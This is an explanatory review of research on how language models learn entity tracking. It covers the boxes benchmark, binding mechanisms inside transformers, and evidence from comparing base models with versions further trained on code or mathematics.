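# Where language models' entity tracking ability comes from in training

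## What is entity tracking, and how is it tested?

Entity tracking is the ability to follow the properties or states of the things mentioned in a text, including any changes to them. Suppose a recipe has an instruction to put eggs, sugar and flour in a bowl and mix them into a light batter, followed by a note that the final batter should have no lumps. The reader has to recognize that "a bowl" introduces something new, that "a light batter" and "the final batter" refer to the same thing, and that the eggs are now part of it. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) separate these abilities and study the last one, following what happens to each thing as the text goes on.

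A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers don't program entity tracking into it, so any model that has the ability learned it in training. Since models are trained in several stages, on mixtures of prose, code and mathematics, it is not obvious which stage or which data produced the ability.

The ability has two parts, and training may affect them differently. Binding means linking an entity to its attribute within the text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ask which city Bob lives in. The model can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand in its weights, the numbers set by training. But the link between Bob and Thailand holds only in this passage, so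 the model has to represent it while processing the text. Updating means revising such a link when a later sentence changes the facts, for instance if Bob moves to Paris. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, call binding a prerequisite of entity tracking, which seems right because a model can't revise a link it hasn't made. But a model could look up stated facts perfectly and ignore every change, and it would still score well on a test that asks only about unchanged facts.

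### Seven boxes and three operations

In Kim and Schuster's boxes task, a model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by a series of operations that change the contents. Each operation is a sentence about an object being put into a box, removed from a box, or moved between boxes. The model then has to say what a box contains at the end. For example, suppose Box 2 starts with a cup and a rope, and each of the other six boxes starts with a single object. The operations are: "Put the bell into Box 2. Remove the rope from Box 2. Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 5."

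| Box | Start | After the put | After the removal | After the move | Operations affecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | key | key | key | key | 0 |
| 1 | lamp | lamp | lamp | lamp | 0 |
| 2 | cup, rope | cup, rope, bell | cup, bell | bell | 3 |
| 3 | drum | drum | drum | drum | 0 |
| 4 | coin | coin | coin | coin | 0 |
| 5 | shoe | shoe | shoe | shoe, cup | 1 |
| 6 | map | map | map | map | 0 |

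The right answer for Box 2 is the bell alone, and reaching it requires applying the operations. Repeating the initial description would give the cup and the rope, while listing every object mentioned together with Box 2 would give the cup, the rope and the bell.

No operation affects Box 4, however, so a model can answer correctly by copying "the coin" from the first sentence. Box 4 is one of five boxes, out of seven, that the operations leave unchanged. A program that ignored all three operations and repeated the initial state would therefore score 5 out of 7, or 71%.

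### The design of Kim and Schuster's test

The concern that models can succeed through shortcuts came from a 2021 study in which Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained a classifier to read the state of beakers of coloured liquid from a language model's internal vectors. The classifier got 75–76% of the states right. Kim and Schuster re-examined the data and found that in 62.7% of cases the beaker was still in its initial state. In another 24.9% it had been full and ended up empty, so an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" was enough to determine the answer without any history. On the remaining 12.4% of cases, the classifier's accuracy was 3.1%.

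So they generated their own data. Each scenario has seven boxes, at most three objects in a box (two on average at the start), and 12 randomly chosen operations, all possible given the current contents. The objects come from a list of 100 nouns for things that fit in a box, such as a book, a rock or a brain. A model can't use general knowledge to guess which box holds the rock, as it could to guess that eggs end up in a bowl. No operation simply empties a box, because the box's earlier history would then no longer matter. The test includes a question about every box at the start and after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario, across 2,200 scenarios.

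The model receives a general instruction, two worked examples to show the format, the description with its operations, and an unfinished sentence of the form "Box 2 contains". An answer is correct only if it names all the objects in the box and no others, in any order. Kim and Schuster also wrote harder variants. In one, the worked examples use different wording and different objects from the test items (such as a furby in Container A), so that a model cannot succeed by filling slots in a familiar sentence. Another adds the operation "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which names no object, so the model has to work out what Box 2 contains from the earlier text. A third places a blue guitar and a red one in different boxes, then refers only to "the guitar".

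Kim and Schuster split their results by the number of operations that affected the queried box and by whether its contents differ from the initial state, rather than reporting one overall score. A single operation changes at most two boxes, so an average over all questions would mostly reflect performance on easy ones. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) keep the split by operations for this reason in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, and treat the zero-operation questions as trivial.

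Kim and Schuster also compare the results with a random baseline, which outputs zero to three objects drawn from those that appeared in the same clause as the queried box. This baseline is harder to beat than guessing from all the objects in the story. In the example above, Box 2 holds the cup, the rope and the bell after the first operation, and these are the only objects mentioned with it. If the baseline picks each number of objects equally often, it gets the full answer one time in four. A guesser choosing from all nine objects in the same way would be right one time in 336, because it would also have to pick the right combination of three out of 84. A model that beats the baseline is therefore doing more than associating objects with the box they were mentioned beside.

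The test has weaknesses, some of which its designers concede. It measures only behaviour, so a model might fail because it composes sentences badly rather than because it loses track of the boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, object that the format is closer to a reasoning puzzle, or to running a program, than to reading. They wrote short stories in which up to four objects move between up to four locations, and asked where one object ended up. The stories are more natural, but the question is easier in one respect, because the last sentence that moves an object can be enough to locate it, whereas the contents of a box may depend on several sentences.

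Tang and colleagues found a different gap in the boxes data. Each kind of object exists only once, so the test cannot detect a model that responds to "remove the jar from Box 2" by suppressing the jar everywhere. Detecting this requires a story with a jar in two boxes, or one where somebody puts the jar back.

### The version without operations

Researchers studying how a model does the task internally have mostly used a simpler version. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) keeps the seven boxes but drops the operations. It labels the boxes with random letters instead of numbers, and every object name is a single token (the unit of text a model processes, either a word or a piece of one). The correct answer is then one token at a known position, which makes it easy to measure how a change inside the model shifts that token's probability. Picking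 one of the seven objects at random gives an accuracy of 0.14.

Prakash and colleagues also reversed the order of the box and the object in the description. In the original wording, the description includes "Box F contains the coin", and the model later has to continue "Box F contains the". It can do this by finding the earlier text that best matches the end of the prompt and copying what came next. In the reversed wording, the description is "the coin is in Box F, the drum is in Box Q", so "Box F contains the" doesn't appear earlier. The longest match is "Box F", which is followed by a comma and then the drum, the wrong object. To get the coin, the model has to use the link between the box and the object that came before it.

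This is a clean test of binding only, since all its questions are zero-operation questions in Kim and Schuster's sense. Kim and colleagues warn that scores on the modified version may not agree with scores on the original, and a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on the other.

### How a transformer carries information

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and it must contain everything the model has computed about a token by a given layer. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and each head learns its own rule for which positions to copy from. The layer's other component, the MLP, transforms the vector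 at each position separately. Since only attention moves information between positions, studies of binding focus on the attention heads.

The best understood of these are induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as heads that complete repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first the vector for B contains no information about A, so a head at the second A can't use A to locate B. A head in an earlier layer has to copy the identity of A into the vector for B. Then a head in a later layer, at the second A, can attend to the vector marked "preceded by A" and copy B. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified induction heads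 that copy whole words, working in parallel with the ones that copy token by token. Copying of this general kind is enough to answer the zero-operation questions in Kim and Schuster's wording, and the reversed description is meant to prevent that.

A circuit is a set of components that jointly carry out a task, such as an induction head and the earlier head that feeds it. To check a proposed circuit, Prakash and colleagues replace the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output, then divide the resulting accuracy by the full model's. They call this ratio faithfulness. A value of 1.0 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

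An easier method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some piece of information, such as whether the cup is in Box 2, from the model's internal vectors. The beaker experiment used one. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, but the model may never use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two passages and replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from the other. If the answer changes accordingly, the value helped determine it.

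### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt used patching to find out how a model keeps Alice's country apart from Bob's. They propose that the model attaches the same abstract marker, called a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. Alice and France might both carry marker 0, and Bob and Thailand marker 1. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model looks up the country with Bob's marker.

This explanation predicts that if the vectors for "France" are replaced by those for the first country in another passage, say Italy, the model should place Alice in Italy and leave Bob where he was, because the new vectors also carry marker 0. LLaMA-30B, the main test model, did this. The explanation also predicts that moving the vectors around should not matter, since the marker moves with them. Shifting the two entities past each other did leave the answers almost unchanged.

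The markers also turn out to have a simple form. Write *f*(*a*) for the part of the vector that represents attribute *a*, and *b*(*k*) for marker *k*. The hypothesis is that the model just adds them:

vector for attribute *a* in pair *k* = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

If so, averaging over many passages and subtracting gives the difference between the markers, *b*(1) − *b*(0). Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their markers without changing the countries themselves. The exchange reduced the model's accuracy on questions about the two people from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03, because the model now gave each person the other's country. Exchanging the markers on the people as well brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors instead of the marker difference had almost no effect. I think this is very direct evidence that the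 model uses these vectors, at least for two pairs in a fixed sentence pattern.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that this account does not explain, because the model used a different mechanism. Tang and colleagues describe the markers as order IDs, so a vector encodes roughly "first pair" or "second pair". This fits the result about moving vectors, since a vector can encode the same place in the order wherever it is moved. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) calls retrieval by position the prevailing view, but its experiments show that this retrieval becomes noisy for pairs in the middle of a long list, where models also rely on other signals.

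### Training stages and the evidence about them

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token over an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers may then continue pretraining with the same objective on a large new body of text, such as code. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as worked arithmetic problems. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good replies; preference tuning, which uses judgements of which reply is better; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Kim and colleagues group these methods under the name "alignment tuning". Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training.

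Most of the evidence about where entity tracking comes from is based on comparing pairs of models. For instance, Code Llama is Llama 2 with further pretraining on 500 billion tokens, mostly code. The two models are identical up to that point, so if Code Llama does better on the boxes task, the further training made the difference. This is much stronger evidence than Kim and Schuster's original comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, because OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-3.5's training.

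But further training changes several things at once. Kim and colleagues point out that one of the mathematics datasets in their comparisons is about 100 times smaller than Code Llama's code data, so a weak effect of mathematics could be due to the smaller amount of data. Some of the mathematics models learned from problems in instruction format, while the others learned from ordinary text and had already trained on code. Comparing a base model with its further-trained version also reveals little about where entity tracking originates, because the base model has already been pretrained, and developers now customarily include some code in pretraining data.

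Checkpoints show when an ability appears and what else appears with it. The Pythia and OLMo 2 model families are useful here because their developers released both the training data and the intermediate checkpoints. Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, since a great deal changes in a model between two checkpoints. Researchers can strengthen the evidence by removing a component that appears at the same time as the ability, as they did with induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that these heads emerge abruptly during training, just as the model gets sharply better at using its context. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the follow-up in small models, where removing the heads reduced the models' ability to use context. This shows that the trained model depends on the heads, but not which texts in the training data produced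 them.

To test whether a property of the training data causes binding, a researcher can train small networks from scratch, changing that property and holding the rest fixed. If binding consistently appears in one network and not the other over repeated runs, the property caused the difference. However, these networks are very different from real models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, and synthetic pairs of items and labels. A network like that can show that certain data are sufficient for a mechanism to form, but a large model trained on ordinary text may learn a different one. For example, small transformers trained in earlier work combined successive changes layer by layer, but when Tang and colleagues looked for the same process in CodeLlama-13B, they did not find it.

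## Does further training on code improve entity tracking?

Researchers began to suspect that code matters when two generations of OpenAI's models performed differently at entity tracking. Kim and Schuster gave the boxes task to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (weights), and to text-davinci-003, a member of the later GPT-3.5 series. They also tested two sizes of Flan-T5, a much smaller Google model trained mainly on text and then on about 1,600 tasks with instructions. On boxes whose contents had changed, only text-davinci-003 consistently beat the random baseline. Its accuracy fell as the number of operations on a box grew, but after seven it still gave the full contents in more than 25% of cases.

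Flan-T5 scored high when a box ended up with its initial contents and near zero when it didn't, so it was apparently copying the first description and ignoring the operations. GPT-3 mostly did the same, but it repeated the initial contents less often as more operations affected a box. Flan-T5's test may also have been slightly harder. It tended to stop after the first box when asked about all seven, so Kim and Schuster asked it about one box at a time, and this format lowered accuracy when they tried it with the GPT models. But a harder format is unlikely to explain why Flan-T5 was so accurate on unchanged boxes and almost always wrong on changed ones.

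text-davinci-003 still succeeded when the worked examples used different words and objects from the test, though it did slightly worse once more than two operations affected a box. On the two variants whose operations can be understood only from the earlier text, it beat the baseline when there were few operations, but its performance fell rapidly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew.

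### Code or human feedback?

The model text-davinci-003 differs from GPT-3 in at least two ways. OpenAI trained it on a mixture of text and code, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of outputs steer the training. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kim and Schuster also tested four other OpenAI models. Two from the GPT-3 series, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-001, were trained on human demonstrations but not on a large amount of code. The third, code-davinci-002, was trained on a large amount of code but without human input, and the fourth, text-davinci-002, was trained with both.

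If human feedback produced entity tracking, the two GPT-3 models trained with it should have succeeded, and code-davinci-002, which was trained without it, should have failed. The opposite happened. The three GPT-3.5 models, including code-davinci-002, systematically outperformed the three GPT-3 models.

This comparison is good evidence against human feedback as the source of the ability, but weaker evidence for code. The models trained on code were all from the GPT-3.5 series and the rest were all from the GPT-3 series, so any other change OpenAI made between the two series could have produced the same pattern. OpenAI had disclosed too little about the GPT-3.5 models to rule this out. Kim and Schuster still concluded that pretraining on text alone does not make the ability surface, which this comparison could not establish. Their next paper, with Toshniwal, treats the role of code as a hypothesis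 that still needed testing.

### The open models

For that test, Kim and colleagues used models whose developers had published more about their training. They compared three base models with versions that had continued training on code: Meta's Llama 2 with Code Llama, DeepSeek's general model with DeepSeek-Coder, and Google's Gemma with CodeGemma. The Llama pair came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), and the other two pairs were close in size to the 7B pair. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations behind those in use now.

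The amount of added code differed a lot between models. Kim and colleagues report 2 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-Coder and 500 billion for Code Llama, but give no figure for CodeGemma. In their appendix, they identify the DeepSeek-Coder model as version 1.5 of the 7B base model, and they list DeepSeek 7B as its starting point.

The prompt contained two worked examples, both with the same seven boxes. The first had no operations, so the right answer just repeated the description. The second had six operations, which emptied one box, replaced the contents of two others and moved a map between two more. The prompt then gave a new description, and the model had to state the contents of all seven boxes in order.

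Smaller models often broke this format or left boxes out. To prevent that, the researchers used constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would violate a given pattern. The pattern fixed the words "Box 0 contains", "Box 1 contains" and so on, and let the model fill in any words between them. This raised Llama 2 70B's overall score from 54.95% to 62.13%, so formatting errors had lowered even a large model's score by about seven points. Code is full of rigid formats, so without the constraint, a code-trained model might have scored higher only because it followed the format better.

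The test had 5,012 questions. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of operations that affected the box. The last column is the average of the published scores for questions with at least one such operation, weighted by the number of questions behind each score.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 41.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 14.1 |
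| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Code Llama 7B | 90.9 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.1 | 25.2 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| Code Llama 13B | 95.7 | 60.8 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 20.1 | 40.4 |
| Code Llama 34B | 94.7 | 71.3 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.0 | 71.9 | 43.7 | 31.2 | 21.9 | 49.2 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99.4 | 76.6 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 59.4 |
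| DeepSeek 7B | 71.8 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97.2 | 57.5 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.8 | 45.8 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 24.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 91.3 | 53.8 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 30.2 |

### Where the gains were

The code model scored higher in all five pairs, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek gained the most, going from 6.5% to 38.4% on questions where at least one operation mattered. Llama 2 13B more than doubled its score, and the 70B model gained ten points. At 7B, Code Llama beat Llama 2 by only about five points and stayed below the random baseline on nearly every kind of question with operations.

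Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B do worse than random guessing, as would a model that copies the initial description. A single put, removal or move always changes the box, so after one operation the initial contents are always wrong. After two, the second operation may have undone the first, so copying is sometimes right. The original Llama 7B, which Kim and colleagues tested for their mathematics comparison, fits this pattern closely, scoring 97.9% with no operations, 0.7% with one and 10.5% with two. So DeepSeek-Coder, which scored 57.5% with one operation, differs in kind from its base model, which scored 8.4% and was mostly not applying the operations at all.

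The 70B pair is the clearest evidence that code training affects updating and not only lookup. Llama 2 70B already answered 99.0% of the zero-operation questions correctly. Many of those questions follow several operations on other boxes, so the model could already find the right description in a long text and follow the answer format. That left almost nothing to gain except on updating. Code Llama 70B's lead grew with the number of operations, from 5 percentage points at one operation to 11 at two, 16 at three and 19 at four. At three operations, it answered 308 of the 651 questions correctly, against 203 for Llama 2 70B.

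In the smaller models, part of the improvement was in lookup. Llama 2 7B answered 65.5% of the zero-operation questions correctly, and Code Llama 7B answered 90.9%. These questions make up about a quarter of the test but account for roughly 60% of the 7B model's overall gain, from 21.3% to 31.9%. Most of that gain therefore came from repeating the description more reliably, not from better entity tracking. For Llama 2 13B and DeepSeek, the zero-operation questions account for less than a quarter of the gain.

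Gemma doesn't fit this pattern. The base model already scored well above the baseline at one operation (45.8% against 17.9%), so it could apply a single change fairly often. CodeGemma scored about eight points higher than Gemma at one and two operations, but four points lower at zero. From three operations on, neither version was clearly better than the baseline.

The differences between models at the highest number of operations are mostly noise. Only 29 questions had seven operations on the queried box, so each question changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. Llama 2 13B answered five of them correctly, and Code Llama 13B answered four.

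### Code compared with size

Within the Llama family, larger models did better with or without further training on code. On questions with at least one operation, Llama 2 scored 5.8% at 7B, 17.9% at 13B and 49.2% at 70B. Code Llama scored 11.2% at 7B, 40.4% at 13B, 45.5% at 34B and 59.4% at 70B.

In the Llama 2 family, smaller models with further training on code did not beat larger models without it. Code Llama 7B scored 11.2% against 17.9% for Llama 2 13B, and Code Llama 13B scored 40.4% against 49.2% for Llama 2 70B. Code Llama 34B, which has no Llama 2 model of the same size in the comparison, came closest. It tied with Llama 2 70B at three operations and was within a point at one and at four, but fell ten points short at two. Training the 13B model on code still added 22 points, much of the 31-point gain from moving from Llama 2 13B to 70B.

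A smaller code model can outscore a larger base model from a different family. DeepSeek-Coder 7B scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 13B, though it also scored lower than Llama 2 70B. But the DeepSeek and Llama models differ in much more than their code training, and base models of about the same size vary widely even without extra code. Gemma scored 24.0%, four times Llama 2 7B's score and twice Code Llama 7B's. Something in Gemma's original training helped it more than 500 billion tokens of mostly code helped Llama 2 7B, but these comparisons can't identify what.

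Kim and colleagues infer that scale may matter, since the 7B Llama gained so little, and that the amount of code may matter, since DeepSeek-Coder gained far more at the same size with four times as many tokens. Both are plausible, but each inference rests on very few models. In the Llama family, the middle-sized model gained the most (the gains were 5, 22 and 10 points in order of size). The evidence on the amount of code comes from comparing two families that started from different base models. A better test would measure one model's score at intervals during its code training, say every 100 billion tokens.

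### More code, or more training?

Code Llama differs from Llama 2 in both the kind and the amount of text it trained on, because it trained on another 500 billion tokens. To find out whether the code mattered, someone would have to train Llama 2 13B on 500 billion more tokens of ordinary prose, with the same settings, and compare it with the other two models. If it also reached about 40%, the gain would not be specific to code.

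Kim and colleagues include no such model in their comparisons. They call their pairs minimal pairs and discuss several remaining confounds, mostly about the mathematics data and the variety of alignment methods, but they don't discuss this one. They say they plan to run controlled training experiments.

The 70B model's lead grows with the number of operations, but this doesn't establish that code taught it something specific. A model that had simply become better at everything would also improve most on the hard questions, because the easy ones left no room for improvement. The same study's extra mathematics training partly substitutes for the missing control. It brought little benefit, although most of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code data.

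In the same study, however, Llama 2 7B's chat version, which had alignment tuning but no additional code, scored 35.5% at one operation, against 13.7% for Code Llama 7B. So training without a large amount of code can also move a small model away from copying, and further than training on code did. Perhaps Llama 2 7B could already apply a single operation to some extent, and the prompt failed to bring that out. Constrained decoding makes a model list all the boxes, but it can't make the model treat the task as tracking changes.

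General-purpose models such as Llama 2 are already pretrained on some code, so the experiment compares models trained on some code with models trained on much more. The results are fairly good evidence that a large amount of additional code helps, at least in the Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek pairs, but they can't show that a model trained on prose alone would fail. The evidence for that claim still comes from GPT-3 and Flan-T5.

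Drożdż and Heilbron dispute the importance of code for entity tracking. On their short stories about moving objects, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched human accuracy after training on 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language. The model is less than a tenth the size of the smallest code-trained model that did well on the boxes task. They suggest that code may be important for a test that resembles running a program, but not for following a story.

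But their measure was much more lenient than the one in the boxes task. It compared the probabilities of two continuations, one consistent with the story and one not, so guessing would score 50%. When Drożdż and Heilbron asked base models to produce the location, the models scored at or below chance. This supports their view that a demanding answer format can hide an ability. It also means that the Pythia result is compatible with Llama 2 7B's failure on the boxes task, because a model may track an object's location roughly without being able to work out a full list of contents after several changes.

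The Pythia results also don't settle whether code is necessary, because Pythia's training data included code. So did the training data of OLMo 2, the other family Drożdż and Heilbron studied at several sizes. They acknowledge this and call for experiments that pretrain otherwise identical models with and without code. Those experiments would show whether a model can learn entity tracking from prose alone, while the equal-text control would show whether extra training on code helps more than extra training on prose.

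### Later models

Tang and colleagues report the newest scores on a version of the boxes task, for Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024. With two worked examples and a prompt asking for all the boxes, Llama 3.1 answered 91.5% of questions correctly at one operation, 73.3% at four and 55.3% at seven. Code Llama 70B scored 76.6%, 41.0% and 37.9% in the earlier study.

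These numbers are only roughly comparable. Tang and colleagues used the reversed wording of the description ("the coin is in Box F"), started their boxes with one object on average instead of two, and ran the models with compressed weights. Together, these differences can have a large effect. Code Llama 13B scored 60.8% at one operation in the earlier study and 20.4% in theirs. One cause may be empty boxes, which are common when a box starts with a single object. When Tang and colleagues gave Code Llama no worked examples, many of its errors were failures to answer "nothing", and leaving out the empty boxes raised its score at one operation from 5.1% to 12.6%.

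Llama 3.1 did better on what seems to be the harder wording than any of the models further trained on code had done on the original wording. A model no longer needs a separate stage of code training to do well on the task. This isn't evidence that code doesn't help, because pretraining usually includes code anyway. But that makes it harder to repeat the old comparison between a general model and its code version, since both may now have been trained on so much code that the difference between them reveals little about its effect.

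No boxes-task scores appear to have been published for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the failures described above should not be taken as limits of current systems. The closest evidence comes from *MET-Bench* (2025), which tests models on chess and on a shell game where the model follows an object through a series of swaps. In the text version of the shell game, the most accurate models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, both of which reason at length before answering. The paper links this result to a finding it attributes to Kim and colleagues, that training on structured tasks such as mathematics and coding strengthens state tracking, but they found a consistent benefit only for code. Written reasoning also helps in a different way from code in the training data, because the model can write down the state after each swap and read it back instead of working out the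 final state in one go.

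## Does training on mathematics improve it?

In mathematics, as in code, a later line often depends on values set in earlier ones, so training on mathematics might also improve entity tracking. Two research groups tested the same mathematics-trained model and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with two versions of it fine-tuned on computer-generated arithmetic. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. FLoat-7B was trained on the same data, but with all its weights free to change. On 500 questions from the simplified boxes task, which has no operations, Llama-7B was right 66% of the time and both arithmetic models 82%. The difference is about 80 correct answers, too many to be luck. Vicuna-7B, which was also fine-tuned from Llama-7B but on conversations that users had shared, scored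 67%, so not all fine-tuning produces the gain.

Kim and colleagues then gave Llama-7B and FLoat-7B the original task. When at least one operation affected the box, Llama-7B's accuracy was 4.34% and FLoat-7B's was 5.85%, both well below the random baseline. When no operation affected the box, FLoat-7B was less accurate than Llama-7B, at 89.33% compared with 97.93%.

| Accuracy (%) | Simplified task | Original task, box unaffected | Original task, one or more operations |
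|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 97.9 | 4.3 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 89.3 | 5.9 |
| Guessing | 14 | 41.1 | 14.1 |

### How both results can be true

Llama-7B scored 66% in one of the first two columns and 98% in the other, although neither requires any updating. Word order is probably the main reason for the gap. The original wording lets a model answer by copying the description, and the first worked example in the prompt encourages this. The simplified task has no worked examples, and its reversed wording prevents simple copying.

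In other respects the original task is harder, because the model must give the full contents of all seven boxes instead of a single token. But the copyable wording and the worked examples apparently make the original task easier overall.

If so, arithmetic training could improve binding without visibly improving results on the original task. Llama-7B already scored 98% on unaffected boxes, so it could not have gained 16 points there.

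Better binding also doesn't help much once the contents change. If the rope in Box 2 is replaced with the bell, a model that is better at linking Box 2 to the rope will give the wrong answer more often. To answer "the bell", it has to apply the operations, and Llama-7B showed almost no sign of doing that before or after the arithmetic training. After a single operation, Llama-7B answered 10 of 1,410 questions correctly and FLoat-7B answered 22. Most of FLoat-7B's correct answers on affected boxes (134 of 217) came after exactly two operations, when copying sometimes gives the right answer.

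Even FLoat-7B's small gain on affected boxes may not reflect any tracking. If a random 15% of Llama-7B's answers were replaced with guesses from the random baseline, accuracy on unaffected boxes would fall to about 89%, as FLoat-7B's did. Accuracy on affected boxes would rise to about 5.8%, almost exactly FLoat-7B's score, because guessing does better than copying there. After one operation, however, the mixture would score 3.3%, while FLoat-7B scored 1.6%. FLoat-7B is therefore probably not guessing in quite this way, but a model can gain a point or two on affected boxes just by copying less consistently.

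This explanation of the two results is an inference, since Kim and colleagues warn only in general terms that scores on the two versions may differ. Nobody appears to have published FLoat-7B's scores on object-first descriptions with operations, or on the original wording without worked examples. Changing the wording, examples and operations one at a time would show how much each contributes.

The claim about binding has some independent support, because Prakash and colleagues traced the gain to attention heads that use an object's position to retrieve it. However, it still rests on one base model and one set of arithmetic data. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B give similar results, but both were trained on the same data, so they can't show whether other mathematics would have the same effect. Calculating with long numbers may give a model practice at picking out digits by position, which could explain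 why arithmetic helps, but no experiment has tested this.

There is better evidence that a model can look up a fact but fail to update it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports results for 33 models, mostly recent ones, on a task in which four objects change places through a series of swaps. When there were more swaps than a model could follow, accuracy was 20%, no better than guessing among four options. The models still reported the last swap correctly 89% of the time, so they could read the text. They also answered correctly 96% of the time when the prompt gave the current state, so they could use that fact but couldn't work it out from the swaps.

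However, the separation may not be complete. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B handles an object put into a box much as it handles one in the initial description, but handles removals differently. Better binding might therefore help with put operations but not with removals. FLoat-7B's published scores don't separate the two operations, but the model failed almost every single-operation question, so any such help was small.

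### The other mathematics models

Kim and colleagues also compared four other models with versions further trained on mathematics. OpenMathMistral is the general model Mistral 7B further trained on 1.8 million synthetic solutions to school and competition math problems. DeepSeek-Math starts from DeepSeek-Coder, and the two Llemma models start from Code Llama. The last column is a weighted average, as in the code comparison.

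| Starting model and mathematics version | Mathematics data | Box unaffected (%) | One or more operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B → FLoat-7B | synthetic, instruction format | 97.9 → 89.3 | 4.3 → 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B → OpenMathMistral | synthetic, instruction format | 96.0 → 90.9 | 28.0 → 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B → DeepSeek-Math | natural text | 97.2 → 98.9 | 38.4 → 41.5 |
| Code Llama 7B → Llemma 7B | natural text | 90.9 → 84.7 | 11.2 → 16.4 |
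| Code Llama 34B → Llemma 34B | natural text | 94.7 → 95.2 | 45.5 → 47.9 |

OpenMathMistral did worse than Mistral at every number of operations except seven, where it answered 6 of 29 questions correctly and Mistral answered 3. Accuracy dropped most at one operation, from 50.3% to 34.4%. Unlike Llama-7B, Mistral could often apply a single change, and the mathematics training made it worse at this.

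All three models given further pretraining on natural mathematical text improved slightly on affected boxes. Llemma 34B scored 47.86%, against 45.46% for Code Llama 34B, and almost all of the difference came from questions with one or two operations. With three or more, Llemma answered 318 of 1,216 questions correctly and Code Llama 314. DeepSeek-Math's gain was spread more evenly across numbers of operations. With three or more, it answered 301 questions correctly, against 249 for DeepSeek-Coder. This is the best sign in these comparisons that training on mathematics might help with longer series of changes.

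Kim and colleagues conclude that mathematics brings marginal gains at best, which fits the larger models better than the smallest Llama pair. Llemma 7B gained five points over Code Llama 7B, about as much as Code Llama 7B had gained over Llama 2 7B. Nearly all of Llemma's gain came at one operation, where accuracy rose from 13.7% to 26.8%. At this size, then, the data don't show that code is more useful than mathematics. In the DeepSeek family, however, training on code added 32 points, and the mathematics that followed added 3.

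### Is it a fair comparison with code?

The mathematics models had much less new data than the code models. For OpenMathMistral, the gap was probably larger than the factor of 100 that Kim and colleagues give. Its dataset is 1.5 gigabytes, which at a typical four characters per token makes it closer to a thousand times smaller than Code Llama's. DeepSeek-Math had 120 billion tokens of mathematics, which is closer to Code Llama's total but far below DeepSeek-Coder's.

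The kind of data also differs. The synthetic datasets are the ones in instruction format, so the comparison can't show which of these two properties explains the weaker results.

The prompt's format could affect a model's score without affecting how well it tracks entities. FLoat-7B and OpenMathMistral apparently received the same plain prompt as the base models, which may be unfamiliar to a model just trained on mathematics problems. Drożdż and Heilbron found that instruction tuning could greatly improve a model's stated answers while its preference for the correct continuation stayed the same or got worse. The reverse may have happened to OpenMathMistral, leaving it able to track boxes as well as Mistral but less reliable at stating their contents. Comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to right and wrong answers would test this.

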